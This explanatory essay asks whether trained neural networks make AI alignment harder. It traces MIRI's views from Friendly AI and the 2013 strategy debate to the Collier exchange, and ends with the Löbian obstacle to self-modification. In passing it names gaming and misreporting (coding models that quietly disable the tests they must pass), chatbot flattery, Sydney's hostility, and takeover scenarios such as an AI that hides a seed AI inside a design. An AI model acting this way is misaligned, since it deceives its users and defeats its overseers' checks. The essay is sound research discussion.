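# Whether opaque neural networks make AI alignment harder

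## How trained networks differ from designed programs

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals and behaviour match what people want from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, argue that the problem became harder when neural networks became the first capable AI, because nobody can look inside a network and tell what its goals are or why it acts as it does. Optimists answer that a network is easier to shape than any person or animal, because its makers can inspect, copy and adjust every number in it.

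The dispute stems from a difference between software that people write and software that training produces. A simple example of written software is a one-line thermostat program that switches on the heating if the room is below 20 degrees. Anyone who opens the program can find the goal, 20 degrees, change it to 18, and know what the thermostat will do before running it.

The free chess engine Stockfish has used both a handwritten function and a trained network to evaluate positions. It looks ahead through possible moves and gives each position it reaches a value. For years it calculated this value with a formula that experts had handcrafted from chess concepts. In August 2020 the developers added an alternative, a small neural network that takes in basic facts about the position and had been trained on the evaluations of millions of positions (Stockfish, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*). In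 60,000 fast test games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 points on the Elo rating scale. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the handwritten function, it was about 250 points weaker, according to Stockfish wiki text reproduced in a Lichess post, *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*. The later Stockfish 16.1 evaluated positions only with neural networks, according to its release notes.

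Someone who wanted the old engine to play more cautiously around its king could look for the lines about king safety and raise a number there. The network has no such lines. It may well compute something that amounts to king safety, but if so the computation runs through a great many unlabelled numbers, and the practical way to change its play is to train it again on different data. (Stockfish is still a mixed case. People write its search, and the rules of chess settle what winning is, so a strange evaluation can at worst lose games. In a language model the network does nearly all the work, and no rulebook defines success.)

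In this dispute, a *designed AI* is one whose makers wrote and understood its method of forming beliefs, goals and plans, even if it learned its facts. A *trained network* gets its behaviour from automatic adjustments to its numerical weights.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (2021), explains machine learning as a search over programs. A poor tic-tac-toe player cannot write down a strong strategy, but could in principle list every possible strategy, have them all play each other and keep the winner. The player would then have a strong program without knowing why it is strong. The search needs a space of candidate programs, examples or games to try them on, a score, and a procedure for moving towards better candidates.

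In a neural network the candidates differ only in their *weights*, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that determine what it does. Cotra's smallest example has ten. Three input numbers come in, and the network multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

h₁ = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

Three more weights turn the same inputs into a second number, h₂. These six weights form the first *layer*. Four more weights form the second layer, which combines h₁ and h₂ in the same way into two outputs. Without replacing negatives with zero, or some other nonlinear step, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

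The six weights of the first layer, arranged in three rows and two columns, form a *matrix*, a rectangular table of numbers. Large networks have the same parts, but many more of them. An explainer from IBM compares GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to 577 spreadsheets with one small number in each cell, usually between −1 and 1. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 repeats its basic block of layers 61 times. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights.

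The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some set of examples. Training tries to make it small, and the usual method is *gradient descent*. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. The method then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

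new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

A network with a single weight can illustrate gradient descent. Suppose the output is w × x, the weight starts at 1, and the one training example has input 2 and correct answer 6. The output is 2. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16, and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, which gives an output of 3.6 and a loss of 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps move the weight towards 3, where the loss is zero.

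A network can have billions of weights, so trying random tweaks and keeping the good ones would take far too much computation. Cotra explains that the gradient avoids this by showing how to adjust all the weights at once to improve performance. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent.

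The update rule does not specify how the network should reach its answers. Training treats two settings of the weights as equally good if they have the same loss on the training examples, even if they would behave differently on other inputs. An engineer can read the line that defines the loss, but that line is part of the training code. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that the intelligible code is the code that adjusts the weights, and that an engineer can know a great deal about it while knowing very little about what the weights do.

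*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list by MIRI's Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster, makes the stronger claim that training hard on an exact loss does not create a goal inside the network that matches the loss. His evidence is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception. This is only one case, and evolution differs from gradient descent in many ways. Yudkowsky expects readers to object that gradient descent passes more information into the system than natural selection did. Even without this analogy, a low loss shows only that the outputs were good on the examples measured, and many different inner workings could have produced those outputs.

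### From predicting text to earning rewards

Developers train a language model in stages, and the first, *pretraining*, uses by far the most text. The network receives a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Gradient descent on this loss over an enormous body of text produces a network that continues text well. It will follow a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on which usually comes next in similar text.

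Further training turns this into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers and lower its prediction loss on those, which is *supervised fine-tuning*. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In its simplest form the rule is

new weights = old weights + step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the output

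The plus sign is there because the weights now climb towards higher probability instead of descending towards lower error. A large reward pushes the model strongly towards whatever it just did, and a negative reward pushes it away.

The reward can come from people who compare or grade answers, usually through a second network that learns to predict their grades. It can also come from another AI that grades the answers, or from a task with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Many recipes mix these with simpler methods related to reinforcement learning. For Llama 3, Glenn Lockwood's notes, *Llama 3.1*, list supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and training on the best) and direct preference optimisation (raising the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one without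 a separate reward network).

Developers choose the texts, graders and tests at every stage of training, but they never write a goal into the finished network the way a programmer writes a target of 20 degrees into a thermostat. They may describe the character they want and train the network towards it, but the description affects the weights only through scores and examples, or else the model receives it as more text to read.

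### Alignment, goal stability and opacity

*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) defines alignment narrowly, as shaping the preferences and behaviour of a powerful artificial mind so that it does not kill everyone. The broader definition at the start of this section also covers preventing an assistant from flattering its users or cheating on a test. The dispute over opacity is mostly about the narrow problem, though nearly all the experiments concern the broader one.

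A system's goal here means the outcome that its choices tend to bring about across many different situations. A person can read a thermostat's goal in its code, but has to infer a trained network's goal from its behaviour or its internal numerical values. Some networks may not have a single, clear goal.

*Goal stability* means that an AI's goals stay the same when it modifies itself or builds a new AI as its successor. If a thermostat could rewrite its own program to run faster, an engineer could check that the new version still had a target temperature of 20 degrees. When a trained network produces its successor by more training, billions of weights change, and neither the engineer nor the network can check the goal this way because no line of code states it.

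A system is *opaque* when people can inspect its parts but cannot tell from them why it acts as it does. In arguments, people use the word for three complaints that should be kept separate: that the network's numbers are hidden, that they are unexplained, and that they come without guarantees.

A network's weights are hidden only from people who don't have the file. Meta (2024) offers the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for download under a licence dated 23 July 2024, and anyone who accepts the terms can look at all of them. Companies that sell access to a model but keep its weights private can still see the weights themselves. In this sense, a network is never opaque to whoever trained it. It is in one respect more open than a brain, where measuring the strength of a single connection is a hard laboratory problem.

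Yudkowsky usually uses "opaque" to mean *unexplained*. Someone who has a network's weights can print any of them and still be unable to tell whether the network will answer honestly, or which weights affect this. This kind of opacity comes in degrees. Researchers have worked out completely how some tiny networks do arithmetic, and have found parts of larger ones that respond to a recognisable subject, but most of what a large model computes remains unexplained.

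Even a full explanation of how a network works would not guarantee how it behaves. Every line of the old Stockfish evaluation was readable, yet nobody could prove from it that the engine would find the best move. In a September 2021 online discussion that MIRI later published, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed running only AI software that carries a machine-checked proof that its behaviour stays within safe limits. He said that provable bounds on a network's arithmetic are available, typically for about twice as much computation as usual. Yudkowsky replied that such theorems concern rounding errors, which were never the danger. He added that even with far more legible representations, there would still be a gap between what one can prove and what one wants to be true. Omohundro answered that the proof could cover the outside world too. To guarantee that a robot butler stays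 on the premises, for example, one would write a formal model of the robot's position and of the boundary. That seems right for the butler, but Omohundro granted that he did not yet know how to constrain a system's use of language this way, and language is most of what current models produce.

The three complaints call for different remedies. Publishing the weights addresses only the first. An explanation of the weights might let people spot a bad goal without letting them prove that none exists. None of the three complaints settles whether people can *change* a network reliably, since gradient descent alters networks every day without anyone understanding them, and the optimists' case starts from that fact.

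### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

Yudkowsky's phrase for the unexplained kind of opacity has become a slogan. He used an early form in that same exchange with Omohundro, "giant inscrutable vectors of floating-point numbers" (a vector is a list of numbers, and floating-point is the format in which computers store fractions). *AGI Ruin* replaces vectors with matrices and tensors (a tensor is a table that may have more than two dimensions). In March 2023 he wrote "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" for general readers in TIME, and he returned to matrices in the TED talk. That July, in a podcast conversation whose transcript Scott Aaronson (2023) posted on his blog, he used the phrase alongside a second description of AIs, as "grown more than built". The 2025 book strengthened this to "grown, not crafted", which a review in Lawfare identifies as one of the book's core sources of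 danger.

In the slogan "giant inscrutable matrices", the words "giant" and "matrices" accurately describe how a network is stored. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post from spring 2023 that argues against the slogan, agrees that engineers create huge blocks of random numbers and adjust them step by step, and that the result is unintelligible in raw form. But it disputes that the matrices are the cause. It argues that any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 does would have to encode a comparable amount about the world, and would be about as hard to understand whatever its parts were. It considers matrix arithmetic the easiest to study of the known ways to build general intelligence, and much easier than living neurons.

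The post also objects to the word "inscrutable" because confusion is a property of the observer. An astronomer in 1600 might have despaired of understanding Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, but Kepler found his laws in them. The comparison is a fair warning against giving up early. But Kepler's laws fit on a page, and nobody yet knows whether a language model has a description anywhere near that short.

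## What early AI-risk writers said about neural networks, and how their view changed

Yudkowsky was calling neural networks opaque by 2008, when they were weak and he did not expect them to lead to general intelligence. He later changed his mind about which methods would produce capable AI and how soon. He still considers a method unsafe if its users cannot see how it reaches decisions, although his reasons have partly changed.

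### Friendly AI as a design problem

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its first aim was to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to make one benevolent. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world, whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He wrote that designers could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because that would fail in the long run, and that they should assume nobody could constrain it by force. Safety therefore depended on the AI's goals, which he treated as something for programmers to design.

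Yudkowsky pictured an AI that would understand its programmers' intentions well enough to notice their mistakes, rather than one that followed a list of handwritten rules. Ideally, it would redesign itself if a later researcher found a better philosophy of Friendliness. Its makers had to understand the machinery that turned their intentions into its goals. He also described perfect software as an ideal to consider before making any compromises. Its designers would know that it was perfectly reliable and could easily explain why to people who do not program, a standard no trained neural network comes close to meeting.

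In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected that the user of a neural network has no idea how it makes its decisions and cannot easily find out. He also objected to evolutionary programming, which produces computer programs by random variation and selection, because the resulting code does what the user asks most of the time under test conditions, but may also do something else. Friendly AI as he conceived it had to improve itself repeatedly while preserving its target precisely, and he thought the most powerful techniques of the day were basically incompatible with that.

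His nightmare scenario was that mature, powerful, publicly available techniques could be combined to build an unfriendly AI but not a friendly one. To build a friendly AI, researchers would then have to redo three decades of work from scratch. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which programmers failed to foresee a later requirement and the repairs were very expensive.

This forecast has held up well, since the techniques that matured and spread were opaque. But the incompatibility he described was with Friendly AI as he defined it. Someone who thinks that an AI could stay safe even if its goals changed slightly, or that a safe AI need not rewrite itself at all, can accept everything he said about neural networks and still reject his conclusion.

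### Hibbard and the smiley faces

The same chapter criticised Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed in 2001 that intelligent machines should learn to predict human happiness and use the predictions as their emotional values. Yudkowsky compared this to a well-known story, which he said might be apocryphal, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed its tests, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. A network trained to recognise happiness from smiling faces might likewise respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. Yudkowsky asked whether such a network, if it were superintelligent, would fill the galaxy with these pictures.

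In *Reply to AIRisk*, a response to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter, Hibbard (2006) first accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and Yudkowsky makes the same separation when he discusses goals. The correction is fair, but the worry remains because an AI that learns its motives can base them on the wrong feature, whatever algorithm it uses.

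Hibbard next argued that developers can train even a feed-forward network to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. That was true in 2006 and is trivial now. But such training helps only with confusions that the developers think of in advance, and nobody in the tank story had thought of the weather.

He also found a contradiction in the example, since Yudkowsky assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a person. Two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, made much the same objection in 2013. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference, but the programmers would have misunderstood which of the two it was pursuing. This resolves the contradiction, because an AI can know what people want without wanting it too. It also changes how opacity relates to the danger. The network in the tank story makes a mistake,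 but the AI in the 2013 version makes none, and the people who built it cannot see what it is pursuing.

### The 2013 conversation

Yudkowsky gave that reply on 27 October 2013, when he and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three people who doubted their strategy. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements that all five had approved, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* gives the exchange at length. (The editors paraphrased as they went, so the wording is not always the speakers' own.)

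Muehlhauser expected the easiest and fastest route to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He said a team that cared about safety from the beginning would build something very different, as engineers do when they write autopilot software and need guarantees about its behaviour. Yudkowsky agreed about starting from the ground up, and knew of no technique for turning a powerful engine made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI afterwards. Steinhardt instead thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add the safety.

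MIRI expected dangerous AI to be messy and hard to understand. It did not think AI would be readable by default, but hoped that someone careful would build a readable AI before anyone built a dangerous one.

Amodei then asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that care had to begin at the lowest level. Researchers could not say in detail what their perception systems were doing internally, but Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained one. He thought such an AI could probably understand the perception module and its limitations.

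Yudkowsky accepted some opaque components in an AI, which is more permissive than his later slogans would suggest. If one part of an AI proposes mathematical proofs and another part checks them, he thought the source of the proofs didn't matter unless it was a hostile superintelligence able to break out. Amodei offered a harder case, a broad visual system from Google that works by statistical learning. Yudkowsky said he was "basically happy" to attach that to a Friendly AI if the learning algorithm was well understood, the learned numbers were kept separate from it, and the module made no decisions about what to do. He was also fairly relaxed about software that learns how to act in the outside world, at the level of power such software then had, but the same algorithms would worry him much more on a computer the size of the moon.

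He became nervous when learning was used for the AI's control over itself, as when an algorithm like the one in the cerebellum, the part of the brain best known for controlling movement, steers an AI's internal thoughts. The case that made him "throw out [his] hands" was a system that mutates its own policies, keeps whichever worked best in simulation, and lets those policies decide how it modifies itself. He said people might get something useful out of such a system with another 50 years of research, but it scared him.

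This rested on a distinction between beliefs and values. If an AI comes to believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and the parts of the system that still work can detect the error. If some change alters a tenth of its goals, no prediction fails, and the other nine tenths get no sign that anything is wrong. In Yudkowsky's phrase, reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad values. He therefore wanted the top-level specification of values to be explicit code, even if the AI worked out the details by learning about people. He estimated that getting that specification right was about 10 per cent of the job, and that the other 90 per cent was building the rest of the AI so that the specification kept working as the AI improved itself.

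Amodei also suggested that an AI built badly enough to have dangerous goals might misunderstand the world too, and so fail before it could do much harm. Yudkowsky accepted that the two failures were correlated and that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but he thought it could work without being safe. He seems to be right, at least as a matter of logic. But Amodei's claim was about how often the two failures occur together in practice, and nobody present had evidence on that.

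Yudkowsky's 2013 concession about learned perception depends on a neural network identifying what is there and separate, readable code determining what to do. In language models, the same weights hold both knowledge about the world and whatever functions as goals, so these models fall outside what he was willing to accept.

### Transparency as the crux

Participants repeatedly discussed whether people could look inside an advanced AI and understand its plans. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt and Amodei said it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky's recorded view is that a program's internals are often opaque at first and become partly transparent only later.

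Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an AI that designs a facility to cure malaria. The design contains the seed of a second, small AI, which also helps to cure malaria and goes on to do other things. The first AI explains the design without hiding anything, but the explanation is too hard to follow, and the people in charge go ahead because they want the cure. Amodei thought that a decent tool for printing out the AI's internal state would catch this, because it could print the AI's predictions, and the predicted future with the small AI would eventually look very different from the one without it. Yudkowsky agreed that this could work, unless someone had stopped the AI from predicting more than a year ahead because they thought that was safer. Steinhardt called this a strange objection, and it is a little strange. It shows only that reading the internals could fail when combined with that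 particular precaution.

Yudkowsky nevertheless granted that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier to achieve than he thought. Amodei replied that the whole debate seemed to depend on this.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also disagreed about how AI research had historically proceeded. In Yudkowsky's account, researchers first find an algorithm that performs well and only then try to make its internals transparent. If that is hard, they give up and use the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt thought researchers went back and forth between the two, because nobody can get a system to work without debugging it, and debugging takes some understanding. Yudkowsky answered that researchers seek this kind of understanding only until they can fix the bug or put a neat graph in a journal.

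One of Yudkowsky's examples came from his work with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, on a handbook chapter about machine ethics. Yudkowsky had suggested the case of a bank that hides applicants' race from its loan software but finds that the software still rejects black applicants, because it has picked up something correlated with race. According to the published chapter, finding out why may be nearly impossible if the software is a complicated neural network, but is much easier if it is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a person can read from top to bottom. Yudkowsky told the others that something very similar had since happened. Steinhardt was less impressed with decision trees, because each branch may test an arbitrary weighted combination of the inputs, and a reader who cannot interpret the combination cannot interpret the tree. If he was right, some of the methods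 that Yudkowsky contrasted with neural networks were less readable than they looked.

A year after a deep network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky replied that researchers working on the newer kind, deep belief networks, had dropped the old enthusiasm for not knowing how a network works. He said they now looked at the intermediate nodes to see what categories the system was forming, and liked having transparent internals. Steinhardt agreed. But later networks grew much faster than anyone's ability to explain them, so Yudkowsky's rule that performance comes first proved a better guide than his hopeful remark about transparency.

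Amodei pressed Yudkowsky on how much more attention the field would need to pay to transparency. Yudkowsky compared the gap to the difference between existing charities and charities designed first to be transparent to GiveWell and only second to be effective. Amodei pointed out that some charities do manage this. Yudkowsky replied that effort alone would not be enough, and that transparency would have to turn out to be easy because of the nature of AI.

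In the same conversation, Steinhardt described a machine that understands English as well as people do and answers questions from a large store of knowledge. Yudkowsky said that a question-answerer without goals might be possible, but would take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. He thought an AI with goals could help design itself, whereas without that help programmers would have to understand a complete mind well enough to build it. Language models have shown that programmers don't need this understanding, because their developers built machines that answer questions in English without knowing how the machines do it, and mostly without the machines' help. Language models don't settle whether a capable question-answerer can be free of goals.

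### AlphaGo and MIRI's changes of agenda

Neural networks became hard to dismiss in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo combined trained networks with a search through possible moves. In October 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play even better without records of human games, and AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and shogi. Yudkowsky wrote after AlphaGo Zero that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He also took the episode as support for his long-held belief that an AI's abilities can rise very fast once the method is right.

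MIRI's research shifted more slowly. Its 2014 agenda consisted mostly of mathematical problems about idealised reasoners. In 2016 it added a second agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, on aligning advanced systems built with machine learning, and the staff divided their time between the two. Soares, who was then running MIRI, attributed the addition to new researchers arriving with their own perspectives and said it was not a change of strategy. He also had a reason to keep the older agenda, since Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, had just developed logical induction, which Soares considered serious progress on at least two of the big open problems. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

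In November 2018 MIRI announced that it was looking for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and alignable from the start, as an alternative to methods like gradient descent. The 2008 chapter had implied this remedy, which was to develop different techniques if the mature ones could not produce a friendly AI. In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the effort had largely failed, in the sense that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to continue. Because MIRI kept most of the work private, outsiders cannot tell whether the idea was unworkable or whether a small team ran out of approaches to try.

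Yudkowsky did not replace it with another design, and in the 2021 exchange with Omohundro he rejected proofs about networks as a solution. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but its claim that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment matched what Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere. By 2025 the practical conclusion was completely different from that of 2001. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to developing superintelligence.

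### "Grown, not crafted" and Collier's criticism

The book's second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", argues that because training is opaque, people should expect AIs to end up with strange values that nobody can predict or control. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier objects that Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AIs. Like most researchers at the time, he saw little potential in deep learning, a mistake she notes he has since admitted. She argues that the core of MIRI's argument did not change even though the technology turned out to be completely different.

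She objects that if superintelligence is dangerous whatever its architecture, a chapter about how today's systems are made proves nothing. But if the danger comes from growing AIs instead of crafting them, the old argument must have rested on something else. She says it rested on a sudden change of values while an AI improves itself into a superintelligence.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by a member of MIRI, accepts that the danger does not depend on the architecture. It says the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses current systems because readers know them, and because they show how little developers understand and what tools they have. It describes opacity as a massive reason that alignment is hard for the kinds of AI people build today, though not the only one. The reply also says the main problem in the old argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right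 values, or a process that would arrive at them, and denies that the argument was ever about values changing during self-improvement.

The older texts partly support both sides. Collier is right that goal stability was central. The 2008 chapter required the target to be preserved precisely, and in 2013 Yudkowsky estimated that 90 per cent of the work would be keeping the value specification in force through self-improvement. The reply is right that goal stability was never the only concern, since the smiley-face example involves an AI that has the wrong goal from the start. Collier's statement that Yudkowsky assumed AIs would be crafted is true only of the AI Yudkowsky hoped to build. In 2013 he told Karnofsky that people would build an AI without knowing how it works and that it would eventually turn the world into paperclips. He thought it could begin as a "big soup of heuristics" and only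 later turn itself into something with definite goals, which is already close to the book's second chapter.

There is also some evidence that he revised the argument for the new technology. The old thesis was that human values are fragile, so an AI that got nearly everything right but left out, say, music and freedom would produce a future worth very little. The reply quotes him saying recently that the book does not press this thesis because nobody is likely to get that close with current methods. He now expects a trained AI to pick up goals that look roughly right on the training examples but that, outside those examples, are best satisfied by something far from what anyone wanted. This is a different prediction about how things go wrong, and it depends on the AI being trained. Collier's claim that nothing changed is therefore too strong, though a reader of the book could understandably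 miss the change.

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that superintelligence was dangerous by default and that a readable design was the way to make it safe. In 2025 he still thought it was dangerous by default, but he no longer saw a readable design as available. On this reading, opaque networks made alignment harder by taking away a remedy, but they did not create the danger. How much harder they made it depends on whether the remedy would ever have worked, and MIRI never finished a design for Friendly AI.

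Collier also argues that growing AIs may make alignment easier. The most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, and their failures so far have not looked very alien. Chatbots flatter their users for an understandable reason: flattery keeps people using them. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, behaved like a jealous lover, and by 2025 such open hostility was vanishingly rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users. The reply questions how Collier could know what Sydney's motives were, or whether it had any, and cites later failures such as coding models that quietly disable the tests they are supposed to pass. The question about Sydney is a good one, but it also applies to MIRI, which cannot know that a network's motives are alien if nobody can read them.

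In a comment under the reply, Collier withdrew part of her wording about the intelligence explosion (the idea that AIs will improve themselves at a runaway pace) and restated what she stood by. She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. The book's title makes the much stronger claim that it will, and its authors set out to show that no current technique can work. Opacity alone cannot establish this, because being unable to see what a network is aiming at is only a reason to be unsure how it will behave. Being sure that it will behave badly requires a further argument about which goals training tends to produce.

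## Keeping goals fixed by proof through self-modification

MIRI hoped for an AI that would rewrite itself only after proving that the new version kept the old version's goals. If people checked the first version, and each version checked the next, people would know the last version's goals even if its knowledge and methods were far beyond their understanding. Opaque networks ruled out this approach, but how much that loss matters depends on how far the research had got.

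### Why a low error rate was not enough

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) distinguished what an AI achieves from what it is trying to achieve. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might still reveal that it searched for winning positions. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought people might get strong guarantees about an AI's motives, including how it rewrites itself, because its code runs on a chip that is almost perfectly deterministic.

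Researchers wanted guarantees for self-modification because an AI rewriting itself may need to make a million code changes in a row, and none of them can be catastrophic. If it only chooses a bad tactic, it can recover by revising its picture of the world and trying again.

A short calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose each change corrupts the AI's goals with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive n changes is

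(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and n is a million, this is about 0.37, so the AI will probably lose its goals even though each change looks extremely safe. For small p the formula is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so only the product of n and p matters. Keeping the total risk over a million changes below 1 per cent requires a p of about one in a hundred million. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low. To be 95 per cent confident of it, engineers would need roughly 300 million trial changes without a single failure, and they would have to be able to recognise a corrupted goal.

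The independence assumption does a lot of work here, and it is doubtful. Suppose the same checking program approves every change, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it has a flaw that lets the very first change corrupt the goals. If the program has no flaw, every change is safe. The first change then carries a risk of 1 per cent, and multiplying that risk over a million changes would make survival practically impossible, but the true chance of survival is 99 per cent. The formula also keeps p constant. If the first change carries a risk of one in a thousand and each new version halves the risk of the next change, the total never exceeds two in a thousand, however long the process runs. (It could go the other way too, if each version is more complicated than the last and harder to check.)

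Proof was attractive because it would replace a million separate risks with a few shared ones, such as a mistake in the axioms, in the program that checks proofs, or in the description of the hardware. People could spend years examining those before switching anything on.

Yudkowsky and colleagues did not expect the AI to resist this, because most goals give an AI a reason to keep them. In their example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. But they added that the AI must correctly predict how its changes will affect it, and meeting this condition was the technical problem.

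They could point to one theoretical system that did something like this, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Hibbard, who had earlier disputed the smiley-face example, describes it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). One part of the program deals with the outside world. The other searches for a replacement program and a proof that the replacement will score higher on the machine's utility function, which rates how good each outcome is with a number. The machine switches to the replacement once it finds both. Yudkowsky and colleagues called such systems toys, and hoped researchers could extend them step by step to less idealised conditions.

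### The Löbian obstacle

In their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the step from one version of a self-modifying AI to the next. A *tiling* agent approves the construction of agents very much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

In a simplified version of their model, the agent reasons from a fixed set of axioms, T, which covers arithmetic and a description of the world. G is the statement that its goal comes true. The agent takes an action b only if it finds a proof from T that

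b → G

(if it does b, then G). One action it can take is to build a successor. In what should be the easiest case, the successor has the same goal, axioms and rule, and differs only in running faster.

The agent cannot approve this successor by listing everything it will do, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The agent has to reason more abstractly, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they decided to run the machine without knowing its moves. *Vingean reflection*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, uses them as its example of people who justifiably believed that a program was trying to win.

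The abstract argument would go like this:

1. The successor does b only if it has found a proof from T that b → G.
2. If there is a proof from T that b → G, then b → G is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, G follows.

The agent already acts on proofs from T, accepting each one as it finds it. But its own rule requires it to prove line 2, which means proving in advance that every proof from T will be right.

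Here □φ means "there is a proof of φ from T". Line 2 requires a proof of □φ → φ for every statement φ that the successor might rely on. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The derivation uses ordinary facts about proofs. If T proves something, T also proves that it does, because checking a proof is a calculation. If T proves an implication and its first half, T proves the second half, and T can prove this fact about itself. T can also prove that □φ implies □□φ. Finally, arithmetic is rich enough to construct a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability:

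ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of the following:

1. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), because ψ implies □ψ → φ.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by splitting the implication inside the box.
3. □ψ → □□ψ.
4. □ψ → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. ψ, because line 5 is equivalent to ψ.
7. □ψ, because T has just proved ψ.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

So T proves φ, and the only thing it needed was the assurance that a proof of φ would be correct.

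A consistent agent cannot prove that its successor's proofs are trustworthy in general. An agent that could do so could also prove that if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. Because everything follows from a contradiction, it could also prove that any action achieves its goal.

Restricting the trust to statements of the form b → G doesn't help. Löb's theorem applies to each such statement, so T can prove that a proof of b → G would make b → G true only where T already proves b → G without relying on the successor. The agent would again have to examine the successor's possible actions individually.

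*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes between accepting another agent's verdict on one action, which requires endorsing a single judgement, and delegating the power to act, which requires affirming every judgement the other agent might make. The same problem arises when a machine considers rewriting its own code, because it cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite is sound.

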